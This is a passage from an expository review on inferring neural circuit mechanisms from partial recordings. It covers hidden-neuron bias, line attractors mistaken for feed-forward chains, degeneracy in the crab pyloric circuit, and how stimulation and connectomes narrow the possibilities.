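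A hidden neuron can also make two recorded neurons appear connected when no signal passes between them. Suppose a hidden neuron H fluctuates at random and excites two unconnected recorded neurons, A after one step and B after two, both with strength 1. If the noise in each of the three neurons has variance 1, then A and B each have variance 2, and the covariance between B's activity and A's activity one step earlier is 1. All other covariances are zero.

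In a second circuit, there is no H, and A excites B with strength 0.5 after one step. A's noise has a variance of 2 and B's has a variance of 1.5. A again has a variance of 2, B has 0.5² × 2 + 1.5 = 2, and the covariance between them is 0.5 × 2 = 1. Because the noise is Gaussian, no statistic can distinguish the two circuits, even in an endless recording. Stimulating A would distinguish them, because B would respond only in the circuit without H.

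So premise 2 is true in principle for many circuits when the observer records only some of the neurons. *Identifying Network Structure of Linear Dynamical Systems* (2025) makes the same general point about linear networks that an observer measures only in part and does not disturb. *Inferring Active Neural Circuits Using Diffusion Scores* (2026) describes the resulting error for a method that infers influences from the probability distribution of the activity. The method finds which neurons influence which when all of them are recorded, but hidden neurons introduce a bias that depends on their covariance with the recorded ones. More data makes the estimate more precise but does not remove this bias.

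The hidden neurons' own connections are even less certain. In a linear network, doubling a hidden neuron's outgoing weights while halving its incoming weights and its noise leaves the recording unchanged. Similarly, the recordings of He and colleagues' parity network depended on two hidden units only through a product. Replacing hidden neurons with linear mixtures of one another can also leave the recording unchanged. For 900 linear hidden neurons with equally strong, independent Gaussian noise, the mixtures that preserve the noise have 404,550 free parameters.

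### Hidden neurons in spiking networks

Real neurons are nonlinear and communicate in spikes. In *Predicting how and when hidden neurons skew measured synaptic interactions*, Brinkman, Rieke and colleagues (2018) derived effective connections for a model in which each neuron fires at random, at a rate that depends on the other neurons' recent spikes. They replaced the input from hidden neurons with its average given the recorded neurons' activity, and kept only the part of that average that varies linearly with the recorded spikes. The result has the same form as W_eff, except that it depends on the frequency of activity and each hidden neuron on a path multiplies the signal by its gain. At zero frequency and with gains of 1, it reduces to the steady-state formula above.

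Brinkman and colleagues used it to build two small circuits that look alike when only the recorded neurons are visible. In the first, neuron 1 excites neuron 2 directly and also excites a hidden neuron 3, which inhibits neuron 2. Neuron 3 also inhibits itself, which represents the short period after a spike when a neuron is less likely to fire again. A spike in neuron 1 first excites neuron 2 through the direct connection, then inhibits it when the slower signal arrives through neuron 3.

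In the second circuit, neuron 3 no longer inhibits itself. Instead, neuron 3 and a second hidden neuron, which neuron 1 also excites, inhibit each other. After some tuning of the connection strengths, the effective interaction from neuron 1 to neuron 2 was nearly the same as before. An observer recording only neurons 1 and 2 could therefore mistake neuron 3's self-inhibition for the presence of a second hidden neuron.

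Brinkman and colleagues conclude, in almost the same terms as Schierwagen, that inferring a full network from the activity of some of its neurons "is in general an ill-posed problem, possessing several degenerate solutions". But these two circuits match only approximately, and the researchers say that enough data might distinguish them, though the amount could be impractically large. The pair is therefore an example of practical non-identifiability, whereas the circuits in the linear examples match exactly.

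The effect of hidden neurons in a large network depends on how strong the connections are. Brinkman and colleagues simulated networks of 1,000 neurons with a 0.2 probability of each possible connection. If connection strength is inversely proportional to the number of neurons, the hidden neurons have almost no effect. If it is inversely proportional to the square root of that number, the typical difference between an effective connection and the real one can reach about half the typical strength of a real connection. Experiments on cultured neural tissue fit the square-root rule better.

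Among three recorded neurons in one of the networks with stronger connections, effective interactions appeared between neurons that had no direct connection, and one purely excitatory connection looked excitatory at first and then inhibitory. Looking for the network with the fewest connections works for complete recordings, but these results undermine that strategy when some neurons are hidden, because the effective wiring may not be sparse even if the real wiring is.

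Effective connections still support some conclusions about the full circuit. If one recorded neuron has no effective connection to another at any frequency, it has no direct connection to that neuron and no route to it through hidden neurons alone, unless several routes cancel exactly. A route through a third recorded neuron is still possible, but it would show up as effective connections to and from that third neuron. Brinkman and colleagues also suggest that effective connections may sometimes be more useful to know than direct ones. Many circuits send their results onwards through principal neurons, which often influence one another only through intermediate cells. Which arrangement of intermediate cells produced those results may not matter to the circuit that receives them, though it still matters for anatomy.

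### A chain that looks like an attractor

A more modest aim is to identify the type of mechanism a circuit uses without inferring its connections. Qian and colleagues tested whether this is possible using two simulated networks of 500 neurons that both kept a running total of an input signal.

The connections in a circuit can return a pattern of activity with the same shape but multiplied by a number λ, which is an eigenvalue of the connectivity matrix. If an isolated neuron's activity fades with a time constant τ, activity in this pattern fades with a time constant of τ/(1 − λ). The pattern fades as fast as an isolated neuron's activity when λ = 0, lasts 1,000 times as long when λ = 0.999, and never fades when λ = 1.

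A line attractor is a network with one eigenvalue at or very near 1 and all the others well below it. Its activity can rest almost anywhere along one line, so the position can store a total. In Qian and colleagues' version, the largest eigenvalue was 0.999 and the rest were 0.2, so the slowest pattern lasted 800 times as long as any other.

The second network was a feed-forward chain. Each stage passes the signal to the next, and its own activity then decays within about τ. Every eigenvalue is zero, so no pattern sustains itself, but a chain of 500 stages can hold a memory for a time on the order of 500τ. Each stage in this network was a pattern of activity spread over all the neurons, so the chain would not have been obvious from the recordings.

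Qian and colleagues recorded 25 neurons in each network, or 5 per cent of the total. They then fitted a linear model in which five latent variables (quantities inferred from the data) generate the recorded activity. They also gave the model the input signal, and the fits to both networks were excellent.

They judged the fitted mechanisms by a score from earlier research, the base-2 logarithm of the ratio of the longest time constant to the second longest. A score above 1 counts as evidence of an approximate line attractor. Both models scored above 6, so in each the slowest pattern lasted more than 64 times as long as the next slowest. The real chain would score 0, because all its time constants are equal.

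This mistake is partly due to the small size of the fitted model. Five variables in a chain can hold a signal for only about 5τ, so a five-variable model needs a large eigenvalue to reproduce a longer memory. Researchers usually choose the smallest number of latent variables that accounts for most of the variation in the data, which for this chain would be at most two. Recording all 500 neurons would not help a researcher who then compressed their activity into two variables. The trial also lasted only 50τ, and a much longer one might have shown the chain losing its memory.

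### Why symmetric networks are easier

To separate the effect of hidden neurons from the effects of a small model and a short trial, Qian and colleagues turned to linear networks driven by noise, with an unlimited recording. The student has one neuron for each recorded neuron of the teacher. With negligible regularisation, their formula for the student's connections can be written as

W_fit = W_rr + W_rh C_hr C_rr⁻¹

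Here C_rr contains the covariances among recorded neurons, and C_hr those between hidden and recorded neurons. C_hr C_rr⁻¹ gives the best linear estimate of the hidden activity from the recorded activity at the same moment. The fit therefore attributes input from the hidden neurons to the recorded neurons, to the extent that the recorded activity predicts it. If no neurons are hidden, the second term disappears and the student matches the teacher.

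In a symmetric network, the connection from any neuron i to any neuron j is as strong as the one from j to i. If every neuron also has equal, independent noise, C_hr C_rr⁻¹ equals (I − W_hh)⁻¹ W_hr, so W_fit is exactly W_eff. For example, if two neurons excite each other with strength 0.9, the eigenvalues are 0.9 and −0.9, and the slowest pattern has a time constant of 10τ. An observer who records only one of the neurons infers that it excites itself with strength 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, which gives a time constant of about 5.3τ. The observer underestimates the time constant but correctly detects slow activity.

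Qian and colleagues proved that when the teacher is symmetric, the student's longest time constant never exceeds the teacher's. They also proved that if the teacher is close enough to a perfect line attractor, and its slow pattern is spread across the neurons, the student is an approximate line attractor too.

The result changes when influence runs mainly one way. Suppose a hidden neuron excites a recorded one with strength 10 and receives nothing back. Both eigenvalues are zero, so both time constants are τ. The recorded neuron has a variance of 51, on a scale where an unconnected neuron has a variance of 1, and its covariance with the hidden neuron is 5. The formula gives W_fit = 10 × 5/51, or about 0.98. The recorded neuron therefore seems to excite itself strongly, with a time constant of 51τ, although no signal returns to it. W_eff is also zero, so the fitted value matches neither the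 real connection nor the effective one.

This network is non-normal, meaning that one of the activity patterns belonging to its eigenvalues can drive another. Activity can therefore last or grow even if no pattern sustains itself. In normal networks, which include all symmetric ones, these patterns do not influence each other.

Inference fails on the feed-forward chain for the same reason. If the observer records only the last neurons in a long chain, the first recorded neuron receives its input from a hidden neighbour whose activity closely resembles its own. Qian and colleagues approximate the correlation between such neighbours as about 0.96 in a chain of 500 neurons. They proved that, as the chain grows, the student correctly reproduces the links among the recorded neurons but gives the first recorded neuron a self-connection that approaches 1.

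An observer could detect the error in the two-neuron example without new data, because the recorded neuron's activity has a correlation of only about 0.04 with its own activity 5τ earlier, whereas the student's would have a correlation of about 0.91. Adding hidden units to the student does not always fix such errors. Qian and colleagues added 200 when fitting a nonlinear network with 10 per cent of its neurons recorded, and the student's eigenvalues were still too large. In other nonlinear tests, all four fitting methods they used gave the wrong dynamics, and some students settled into repeating cycles that the teacher did not have.

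Several research groups have used models with a few latent variables to argue that real circuits contain line attractors, including one in the hypothalamus that is active during aggression. Qian and colleagues' simulations show that a good fit and a high score cannot establish those claims, though the simulations do not refute them.

### Hidden variables inside one neuron

The hidden part of a system can also lie within a single recorded cell. Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley's 1952 model of the squid giant axon explains a neuron's electrical behaviour with three quantities that they could not observe directly, called n, m and h. These gates run from 0 to 1 and control the flow of ions through the membrane. The potassium current, for example, is

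I_K = g_K n⁴ (V − E_K)

where V is the voltage, E_K is the voltage at which the current reverses, and g_K is the largest possible conductance. Someone who measures this current at one fixed voltage learns only the product g_K n⁴. A conductance of 36 with n⁴ = 0.4 gives the same current as a conductance of 72 with n⁴ = 0.2. Recordings at other voltages may separate the two, if the observer knows enough about the equations.

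Zang, Hao and Cai (2026), in *Retracing Hodgkin and Huxley*, asked whether machine learning could find the gates in the Hodgkin-Huxley model. They simulated 2,600 recordings from the model and trained networks on the current and voltage alone. In some recordings they set the current and measured the voltage, and in others they did the reverse. The main networks had some physics built in, such as latent variables that relax towards a level set by the voltage, but no information about the gates. The team used the true gate values only after training, to fit a translation from each network's latent variables and the voltage to n, m and h.

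The translation recovered the fast gate m almost perfectly when the experimenter set the voltage. Its R² was above 0.99, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no better than always guessing the average. Much of that accuracy came from the voltage, which predicted m with an R² of 0.976 even without the latent variables.

The team then tested whether the network also had the right law for how m changes. They calculated the rate of change of m implied by the network's dynamics and compared it with the Hodgkin–Huxley equation at the same points. The average R² was only 0.27, 0.30 and 0.11 for networks with three, five and six latent variables. The test can give high scores, since it gave 0.995 and 0.970 when Zang and colleagues applied it to the true dynamics in two disguised sets of coordinates.

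The value of m can be accurate while its rate of change is inaccurate, because m changes quickly. In the Hodgkin–Huxley equation, an error in m changes the rate by that error divided by m's time constant. If the time constant is 0.1 milliseconds, an error of 0.01 in m changes the rate by 0.1 per millisecond. The translated dynamics can also introduce a second error by departing from the equation, and this may cancel the first error or add to it.

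The recovered gates did not always generalise to new conditions either. With three latent variables, their average R² was 0.995 on familiar types of experiment and 0.38 on unfamiliar ones. With six, the average on unfamiliar types rose to 0.84.

Zang and colleagues limit their conclusions to the models and translations they tested. They did not prove that the recordings are consistent with several mechanisms, and a researcher who already knows the form of the equations can do much better. Their result concerns a weaker but common inference, that a model containing the right hidden quantities also works in the right way. A researcher studying a real neuron would also lack the true gate values that the team used to fit the translation.

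### Recording more neurons, or different ones

Larger recordings help with the problem of hidden neurons. *Latent computing by biological neural networks* (2025) finds that a circuit's latent dynamics, when reconstructed from a very sparse sample of neurons, can differ widely from the true dynamics even when the observer knows the equations, and that large recordings reduce this error. Gupta, Neveu and Byrne (2026), in *Graph neural network approach for inferring neuronal connectivity*, report that their method for inferring effective connections remained robust in simulated circuits of up to about 750 neurons with 20 or 40 per cent of the neurons hidden.

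But most cortical recordings miss far more than 40 per cent of the neurons, and recording more of them reduces the error slowly. In Brinkman and colleagues' networks with stronger connections, the error depends on the fraction of neurons recorded, f, not on their number, and is approximately proportional to √(1 − f). Increasing the fraction from 1 per cent to 50 per cent reduces the error by only about 29 per cent, and halving it requires recording about 75 per cent of the circuit.

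Recording different neurons at different times makes better use of limited equipment. *A shotgun sampling solution for the common input problem* (Soudry, Keshri and colleagues, 2013) proposes recording a new random subset of the circuit at every moment. The name comes from shotgun sequencing, which assembles a genome from overlapping fragments. The method estimates connections using only each neuron's firing rate and the covariances between pairs of neurons, both at the same moment and one time step apart. Researchers can collect these statistics pair by pair, so they only need to observe each pair together often enough.

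They demonstrated this on a simulated network of 50 neurons, 16 of which had no connections to one another but shared inputs from the rest. After observing only those 16 for five million time steps, they inferred many connections that did not exist. When they observed a new random set of 16 at each step for the same number of steps, most of the false connections disappeared. In a network of 1,000 neurons, they could estimate the connections accurately while observing 10 to 20 per cent of the cells at a time.

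This is an exception to the rule that more data does not help, because the new data include neurons that were hidden before. Soudry and colleagues found that the recording time needed grows roughly with the number of neurons divided by the square of the fraction observed at once. If ten minutes were enough with every neuron visible, observing 10 per cent at a time would take about 17 hours, and 1 per cent about 70 days. The method assumes that synapses stay fixed, but they can change a good deal over 70 days.

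A researcher can also stimulate neurons at random during the separate sessions, as *Recovering Sparse Neural Connectivity from Partial Measurements* (2026) proposes, though this disturbs the activity that made the circuit interesting. Overlapping recordings can also help researchers who want only the latent variables. *Identifying Neural Dynamics Using Nonlinear Interventional State Space Models* (2026) proves that separate recordings can share one set of latent variables, known up to stretching, rotation and shifting. Among other conditions, the neurons common to any two recordings must be enough to determine these variables. The theorem does not identify connections between individual neurons.

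Shotgun recording removes the bias completely only if every neuron in the circuit, and every source of input to it, is observed at some point. In a living brain, some cells lie too deep in the tissue or outside the microscope's field of view. Soudry and colleagues acknowledge that these cells can cause a persistent bias, and they tested their method only in simulations.

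## Living circuits with different parts and the same output

Theorists designed most of the look-alike circuits described so far, and animals may contain nothing like them. If every member of a species had nearly the same connection strengths and ion channels, biologists could measure them once and ignore most of the alternatives. Much of the evidence on whether members of a species differ in these ways comes from a small circuit that moves the stomachs of crabs and lobsters.

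### Degeneracy and redundancy

Gerald Edelman and Joseph Gally, in *Degeneracy and complexity in biological systems* (2001), distinguished degeneracy, in which structurally different elements produce the same output, from redundancy, in which identical elements do. A neuron and an exact copy with the same connections are redundant, and either can replace the other in any conditions. Two neurons with different channels may also produce the same output, but they can behave differently when conditions change.

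Redundancy is a limited problem for inferring how a circuit works. An observer who doesn't know how many copies of a neuron the circuit has may still be right about how that kind of neuron works. Degeneracy is more serious, because an observer's model can reproduce the circuit's output perfectly and still be wrong about the mechanism.

### Twenty million versions of one circuit

The stomatogastric ganglion is a small cluster of neurons that controls the stomach muscles of crustaceans. One of its circuits produces the pyloric rhythm, in which three kinds of neuron fire bursts (rapid groups of spikes) in turn: first the pyloric dilator (PD) neurons, then the lateral pyloric (LP) neuron, then the pyloric (PY) neurons. A pacemaker neuron, the anterior burster (AB), fires along with the PD neurons because electrical junctions link them. The synapses between the three groups are all inhibitory.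 AB and PD silence LP and PY, which fire on the rebound when the inhibition ends, LP sooner than PY.

Prinz, Bucher and Marder (2004), in *Similar network activity from disparate circuit parameters*, asked how precisely an animal must set the strengths in this circuit to produce the rhythm. Their model had one cell for the AB and PD neurons together (the pacemaker), one for LP and one for all the PY neurons. Each cell had eight membrane conductances, which measure how much current each type of ion channel can carry. The team picked five versions of the pacemaker, five of LP and six of PY from a database of almost 1.7 million model neurons.

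Seven synapses connected the cells. Each could have a strength of 0, 3, 10, 30 or 100 nanosiemens (nS, a unit of conductance), and the three synapses onto PY could also have a strength of 1. A strength of 0 means no synapse, while 100 is enough to hold the receiving cell's voltage almost fixed as long as the synapse is active. The number of possible circuits is therefore

5⁴ × 6³ × (5 × 5 × 6) = 20,250,000

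and the team simulated all of them. In about 4 million, or 20 per cent, the cells burst in the right order. For a stricter test, the researchers took recordings from 99 lobsters and calculated the normal range of 15 features of the rhythm, such as its period and the length of each burst. In 452,516 circuits, or 2.2 per cent, all 15 features were within two standard deviations of the lobster average.

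The successful circuits included all 150 combinations of the model cells, and six of the seven synapses took every strength from 0 to 100 nS. The seventh synapse, from LP to PY, was stronger than 3 nS in only 0.1 per cent of these circuits and is also weak in real animals. Prinz and her colleagues showed two circuits with very similar voltage traces, even though every conductance they plotted differed between the two by at least a factor of three.

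They then chose a fast, a medium and a slow rhythm and looked for circuits that came within 10 per cent of each on all 15 features. They found 534 circuits for the fast rhythm, 633 for the medium and 207 for the slow. Even within these groups, most of the synapses varied over the full range.

The same numbers also show that the output is informative. The lobster rhythm rules out nearly 98 per cent of the circuits, and a close match to the medium rhythm rules out all but about one in 32,000. The output constrains the combination of strengths, not each strength separately.

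So many circuits may remain because the model has 31 strengths, while all 15 features follow from only six numbers. The strengths are those of seven synapses, plus eight conductances in each of three cells. The six numbers are the period, the lengths of the three bursts, and the times at which LP and PY start. Prinz and colleagues compared the timing of bursts rather than complete voltage traces, which would contain much more information. They had also selected cells that behaved like the real ones in isolation, which makes it less surprising that all 150 combinations of cells worked.

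The wide variation also appears in models with much simpler neurons. *When can neuronal activity-dependent homeostatic plasticity maintain circuit-level properties?* reports pyloric circuits built from neurons closely related to those in the rate model. All the circuits met a requirement for similar timing, yet 7 of their 15 parameters covered more than 94 per cent of the allowed range.

Nowotny, Szucs and colleagues, in *Models wagging the dog*, questioned the further conclusion that real circuits vary this widely. Only measurements can settle that.

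### Differences between crabs

Some of those measurements predate the simulations. Golowasch, Goldman and colleagues (2002), in *Failure of Averaging in the Construction of a Conductance-Based Neuron Model*, measured three potassium conductances in the same identified neuron in 22 preparations of the crab ganglion. Each conductance varied three- to fourfold, even though neurons of this type have a characteristic firing pattern.

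Goaillard et al. (2009) measured several parts of the circuit and its output in the same crabs. Across 69 animals, the period of the rhythm ranged from 0.53 to 1.44 seconds, but each neuron started and stopped at nearly the same fraction of the cycle in every crab. The parts varied more. In 22 crabs, the average strength (± standard deviation) was 97 ± 32 nS for the synapse from AB to LP and 57 ± 23 nS for the synapse from PD to LP. One neuromodulator (a chemical that adjusts channels and synapses) switches on a current in LP that varied almost sixfold across 15 crabs.

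Measurement error probably does not explain most of this variation, because the activity of ion channel genes was much more similar between the two PD neurons in one crab than between PD neurons from different crabs.

Some of the differences appear to compensate for one another. Crabs with a strong synapse from AB to LP tended to have a weak one from PD to LP. The total strength of the two synapses had a standard deviation of 29 nS, compared with the roughly 39 nS expected if they had varied independently. Part of this relationship could be an artefact. The team calculated both strengths by splitting one combined current, so an overestimate of one tends to go with an underestimate of the other.

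A strength can vary between healthy animals because it has little effect on the output, or because something else compensates for it. Goaillard et al. point out that researchers must know which explanation applies before they can judge how important that strength is. *Inter-Animal Variability in Activity Phase Is Constrained by Synaptic Dynamics* (2022) supports the first explanation for much of the variation. It found that the parameters that most influenced the circuit's timing varied least between animals, while those with little effect varied along with the timing.

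This helps inference somewhat, because an output that is sensitive to a strength is good evidence about it. These are the strengths that seem to differ least from animal to animal. Strengths that barely affect the output are hard to infer. *Rhythmic circuit function is more robust to changes in synaptic than intrinsic conductances* reports the finding in its title from tests of 100 model pyloric circuits with different parameters and similar outputs. A rhythm that survives large changes in a synapse is poor evidence of that synapse's strength.

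The crabs' rhythms also differed in ways that could help predict the strength of one synapse. The strength of the synapse from PD to LP correlated with the point in the cycle at which LP began to fire (r = 0.77), so a linear prediction from LP's timing would account for about 59 per cent of the variation in that synapse's strength among these 22 crabs. If other crabs follow the same pattern, the prediction would work for them too, whether or not the synapse causes the timing.

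### An average that describes no animal

The inverse problem can lack a unique answer for two reasons. First, a recording of one crab's rhythm may not reveal which of many workable circuits produced it, although that crab has only one circuit and further measurements can narrow the choice. Second, the species has no single correct set of connection strengths, because the values differ between crabs. Even the wiring pattern they share is not exactly the same, since a crab can have three, four or five PY neurons.

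Researchers usually handle differences between animals by averaging measurements from many of them. This works for the three-neuron circuit, where every solution lies on the straight line p + 2q = 4. The average of (4, 0) and (0, 2) is (2, 1), which also fits. Averaging can fail when the solutions lie on a curve or a bent line.

Golowasch and colleagues found that averaging the conductances of neurons with the same firing pattern can produce a neuron with a different one. They chose the five adjustable conductances of a model neuron at random 2,000 times and got 164 neurons that fired bursts of exactly one spike. A model neuron with the average conductances of those 164 fired three spikes per burst.

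The reason is that a second spike needs a high sodium conductance to start it and a high level of one type of potassium conductance to reset the voltage after the first. If either is low, the neuron fires only one spike per burst. One of the 164 had a sodium conductance of 400 and a potassium conductance of 20 (in millisiemens per square centimetre), while another had 50 and 100. The values halfway between them are 225 and 60, and neither is low. On a graph of the two conductances, the one-spike neurons form an L, and their average lies in the empty space between its arms.

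Allowing for some variation around the average did not help much. The team built 500 more model neurons from values within one standard deviation of the mean, taking account of how the conductances varied together, but only 28 per cent fired a single spike per burst. Averaging did work for neurons that fired two or more spikes.

If researchers had measured sodium conductance in one group of animals and potassium conductance in another, they would have seen only that both tend to be low and missed the rule that at least one must be low. A model that combines measurements from different animals can therefore fail even if every measurement is accurate. If a modeller then adjusts the parameters until the model works, the result may be a circuit that no animal has.

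### Heat and drugs

Changing the conditions can reveal differences between circuits with the same normal output. Suppose a neuron's firing depends only on a − b, where a is the conductance of a channel that promotes bursting and b is the conductance of one that opposes it. A neuron with a = 6 and b = 4 fires like one with a = 3 and b = 1, because a − b is 2 in both.

A drug that blocks half of the promoting channels reduces the difference to −1 in one neuron and 0.5 in the other, so their firing may now differ. An observer who knew what the drug did and could work out the difference from the firing would have two equations for the first neuron: a − b = 2 and a/2 − b = −1. Their only solution is a = 6 and b = 4.

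Heat has a similar effect on real crabs, although it changes many things at once. *Individual Variability, Statistics, and the Resilience of Nervous Systems* shows recordings from nine animals whose rhythms were all stable at low temperatures. As the temperature rose, the rhythms became irregular in a different way in each animal.

The temperature at which the rhythm stops depends on the crab's past. *How can motor systems retain performance over a wide temperature range?* reports that the sea where the researchers' crabs lived was 6–8 °C warmer than normal in the winter of 2011–2012. Preparations from those crabs had an entirely normal rhythm when cool, but the rhythm continued until 36–37 °C, higher than the researchers had seen in any earlier year. In preparations from 2006 and 2016, the rhythm had stopped by 31 °C.

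Recordings from cool crabs alone would have given little reason to suspect these differences. Heating shows that two circuits differ, but not which channels or synapses are responsible. Identifying those is another inverse problem, though one with more data, because it requires a model of how temperature affects each part.

Neuromodulators can also make circuits with similar outputs behave differently. Prinz and colleagues noted that many of their successful circuits might fail if they also had to work under the neuromodulators that change the rhythm in a living animal. But *Convergent Comodulation Reduces Interindividual Variability of Circuit Output* reports that many neuromodulators present together at low levels make the outputs of different animals' circuits more alike. Outputs may therefore differ more between dissected ganglia than between intact animals.

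### Recovering many possible neurons

In *Fast reconstruction of degenerate populations of conductance-based neuron models from spike times*, Brandoit, Ernst and colleagues (2025) produce a population of model neurons that each fit a recording, whereas traditional methods produce only one.

Their method relies on three quantities that resemble a − b. Each combines the effects of all the neuron's channels at the voltage where a spike begins, and the three cover fast, slow and very slow effects. An artificial neural network estimates these quantities from the times of the spikes. The program then sets some of the conductances at random and calculates the others so that the three quantities match the estimates. Repeating this with new random values gives as many model neurons as the researcher wants, within milliseconds on an ordinary computer.

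In a model with eight conductances, like the one for crab neurons, fixing three combinations of them leaves five dimensions of possible neurons. The spike times provide evidence about the three combinations but very little about where the real neuron lies within those five dimensions. The spread in those dimensions comes largely from the ranges the researchers choose for the random values, as with a Bayesian prior. In the earlier method that Brandoit's team improved, those ranges were slightly broader than those measured in experiments. The method also assumes the researcher already knows which types of channel the neuron has and how each responds to voltage.

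In *Neuromodulation supports robust rhythmic pattern transitions in degenerate central pattern generators*, Fyon, Franci and colleagues (2026) used the same three quantities to control a simulated network that drives four legs. The network can switch from a gallop to a trot without any change in its wiring. Each gait has its own pair of neurons. The network produces a gallop when the gallop pair fires in bursts and the trot pair fires steadily, and a trot when the two pairs swap firing patterns.

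Making the same change to every neuron does not reliably switch gaits, because neurons that fire alike can have different conductances and respond differently. Fyon's team instead used a controller that adjusts each neuron until its three quantities reach a target. The switch worked in all 200 simulated networks, whose conductances varied up to fivefold. Unlike an outside observer, who must infer the three quantities from spikes, the controller calculates them from the conductances.

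The wiring mattered even though the conductances could vary. When a single neuron, rather than a pair, was responsible for each gait, the simulations produced no stable gait. So in this type of network, a stable gallop would be evidence against the single-neuron arrangement.

### How similar the outputs must be

All these results depend on what counts as the same output. A sceptic could argue that degeneracy comes only from loose standards, and that a strict enough comparison would leave only one circuit.

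Mahdavi, Zamanifar and colleagues (2026), in *ApproxBrain*, tested how much the standard matters in a simulation of walking in the fruit fly. The simulation contains 4,604 neurons from the fly's nerve cord, the rough equivalent of a spinal cord. Pugliese and colleagues had earlier reduced it to 148 neurons that still produced a walking rhythm. These were the neuron that receives the stimulus, 144 motor neurons and three neurons in between. Mahdavi's team searched for other small sets that would work. They scored the rhythm from 0 to 1 and measured how far the score fell, on average, over 32 random settings of the model's parameters.

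| Neurons kept between the stimulus and the motor neurons | Average fall in score | Within 0.05? | Within 0.10? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The published three (277, 617 and 1167) | 0.017 | Yes | Yes |
| 277, 617 and 86 | 0.078 | No | Yes |
| A different set of four | 0.090 | No | Yes |
| 277 and 617 only | 0.912 | No | No |

The published circuit was the only minimum the team found with a tolerance of 0.05, but with a tolerance of 0.10 there were at least three sufficient circuits of 148 or 149 neurons. The team concluded that degeneracy depends on the tolerance as well as the circuit.

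The result at 0.05 does not prove that the published circuit is unique, because the team tried only a tiny fraction of the nearly 15 billion ways to choose three neurons from the 4,459 candidates. The result also depends on averaging across the 32 settings. In the worst setting, the published circuit's score fell by 0.332, so it would fail a rule that allowed no fall above 0.05 in any setting. Adding neuron 86 to the published three reduced the worst fall to 0.004.

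Neuron 86 also illustrates the difference between degeneracy and redundancy. Each of the published three neurons has a partner of the same type on the other side of the body, but replacing any of the three with its partner destroyed the rhythm. Neuron 86 was a better substitute for neuron 1167, even though it belongs to a different type.

Which neurons the search keeps also depends on the task. When Mahdavi and colleagues required a rhythm in enough of the motor neurons instead of a strong average rhythm, the old and new sets had only 3 of 11 neurons in common, apart from the stimulus and motor neurons that every set had to include. Some of that difference may come from the search itself, which kept 155 neurons for the original task even though the published 148 were sufficient at the same tolerance.

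Requiring a closer match rules out more circuits, but it would not normally leave only one if the strengths could take any value. In the pyloric database, moving from the range of normal lobsters to a 10 per cent match with the medium rhythm reduced the number of circuits from 452,516 to 633. Even an exact match on six numbers would generally leave 25 of the model's 31 dimensions free. To reduce that number, the observer needs to record something else, such as the full voltage traces or the response to a drug.

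An observer can also detect differences between rhythms that may serve an animal's stomach equally well. In the crabs that Goaillard et al. recorded, the period of the rhythm varied by about 1.5 per cent from cycle to cycle within one animal and by about 19 per cent between animals. Two minutes of recording is therefore often enough to tell two crabs apart.

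## What stimulation and wiring diagrams add

Heating a crab's ganglion disturbs every cell in it. Experimenters can also stimulate chosen neurons by passing current through an electrode or by using optogenetics. In optogenetics, neurons are genetically engineered to have ion channels that open in response to light. Anatomists can trace the connections in a piece of brain with an electron microscope. The resulting wiring diagram, or connectome, doesn't show activity, but it reduces the number of unknowns.

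### Setting a neuron from outside

Suppose a hidden neuron H excites two recorded neurons, A and B, both with strength 1, and A excites B with strength 0.3. H's activity has a variance of 1, and A and B each add independent noise, also with variance 1. Someone who only records A and B will find that B's activity is higher by 0.8 on average for each extra unit of activity in A. The connection from A to B accounts for 0.3 of this. The other 0.5 arises because A tends to be high when H is high, and H also excites B.

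An experimenter who sets A's activity from outside breaks the link between H and A. If A is held at 0 in some trials and at 1 in others, H has the same average activity in both sets, so B's average activity differs between them by 0.3. This works only if the choice of trials is unrelated to H's activity. If H is active when the animal moves, and the experimenter sets A to 1 only during movement, the difference in B again includes H's effect.

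Stimulating A alone does not show whether its effect on B is direct. As before, connections of 0.8 from A to a neuron M and 0.5 from M to B look like a direct connection of 0.4. The experimenter can settle this by stimulating M too. Raising M by 1 raises B by 0.5, so the 0.8 rise in M for each unit of A accounts for the full 0.4 rise in B. Without access to M, the experimenter cannot tell whether A's effect is direct.

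In a linear network that has settled, stimulating each neuron in turn and recording all of them is enough to identify every connection. Let W be the connectivity matrix. If the experimenter adds an input of 1 to each neuron in turn, the resulting changes in every neuron's activity form the matrix R = (I − W)⁻¹, so W = I − R⁻¹.

If some neurons are hidden, the same calculation on the recorded ones gives the matrix of effective connections, W_eff. Fitting a passive recording may not recover even W_eff. In the earlier example of a hidden neuron driving a recorded one, the fit wrongly gave the recorded neuron a self-connection of about 0.98. With that self-connection, a steady input of 1 would raise the neuron's activity by 51, but the real neuron's activity rises by only 1, so a single stimulation exposes the mistake. Likewise, He and colleagues needed to set only one hidden unit, once, to distinguish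 two parity networks with identical recordings.

Stimulating a neuron adds one equation for each neuron's incoming connections. With 1,000 neurons and no other information, the experimenter therefore has to stimulate all 1,000. If a wiring diagram shows that each neuron receives connections from only 100 others, stimulating about 100 neurons can be enough if the responses vary sufficiently.

Stimulation also helps with neurons that rarely fire, because a neuron's outgoing connections can't be inferred while it is silent. Ren, Bok and colleagues (2023), in *Stimulation-mediated reverse engineering of silent neural networks*, simulated a neuron with 100 inputs from a population of 200 cells, two thirds of which fired only once a minute. They used a learning algorithm to estimate the connection strengths from the spikes, and the estimates had a correlation of only 0.44 with the true strengths.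 When they made a random quarter of the cells fire rapidly in each of 15 bouts of stimulation, the correlation rose to 0.97. If each bout used a new random quarter, the 15 bouts would have reached about 99 per cent of the cells, but the connections from any silent cell they missed would remain unknown.

### Stimulation and latent variables

Most recordings from mammals miss too many neurons for this approach, so researchers often fit models with a few latent variables instead. Qian and colleagues showed that such models can fit very well and still have the wrong mechanism. *Identifying Neural Dynamics Using Nonlinear Interventional State Space Models* gives conditions under which stimulation prevents this. Its model is

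xₜ₊₁ = mₜ ⊙ g(xₜ) + Buₜ + εₜ

Here xₜ lists the latent variables at time t, g is the rule by which they change, uₜ is the stimulation, B describes how the stimulation acts on each latent variable, and εₜ is noise. The recorded activity is a noisy measurement of f(xₜ), where f is another unknown function. The list mₜ contains a 0 for every latent variable under stimulation and a 1 for the rest, and ⊙ means multiplying entry by entry. The past therefore has no influence on a stimulated variable, just as it had none on A when the experimenter set A's activity. The paper calls this a hard intervention.

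Its first theorem needs no stimulation. The main assumptions are:

- Two different latent states never produce the same noise-free activity.
- The functions f and g are smooth, and near at least one state g does not erase any information about the latent variables.
- The next state depends only on the current one, plus bell-shaped noise whose size does not change.
- The measurement noise is of a kind, such as Gaussian or Poisson, that leaves the underlying signal recoverable from unlimited data.

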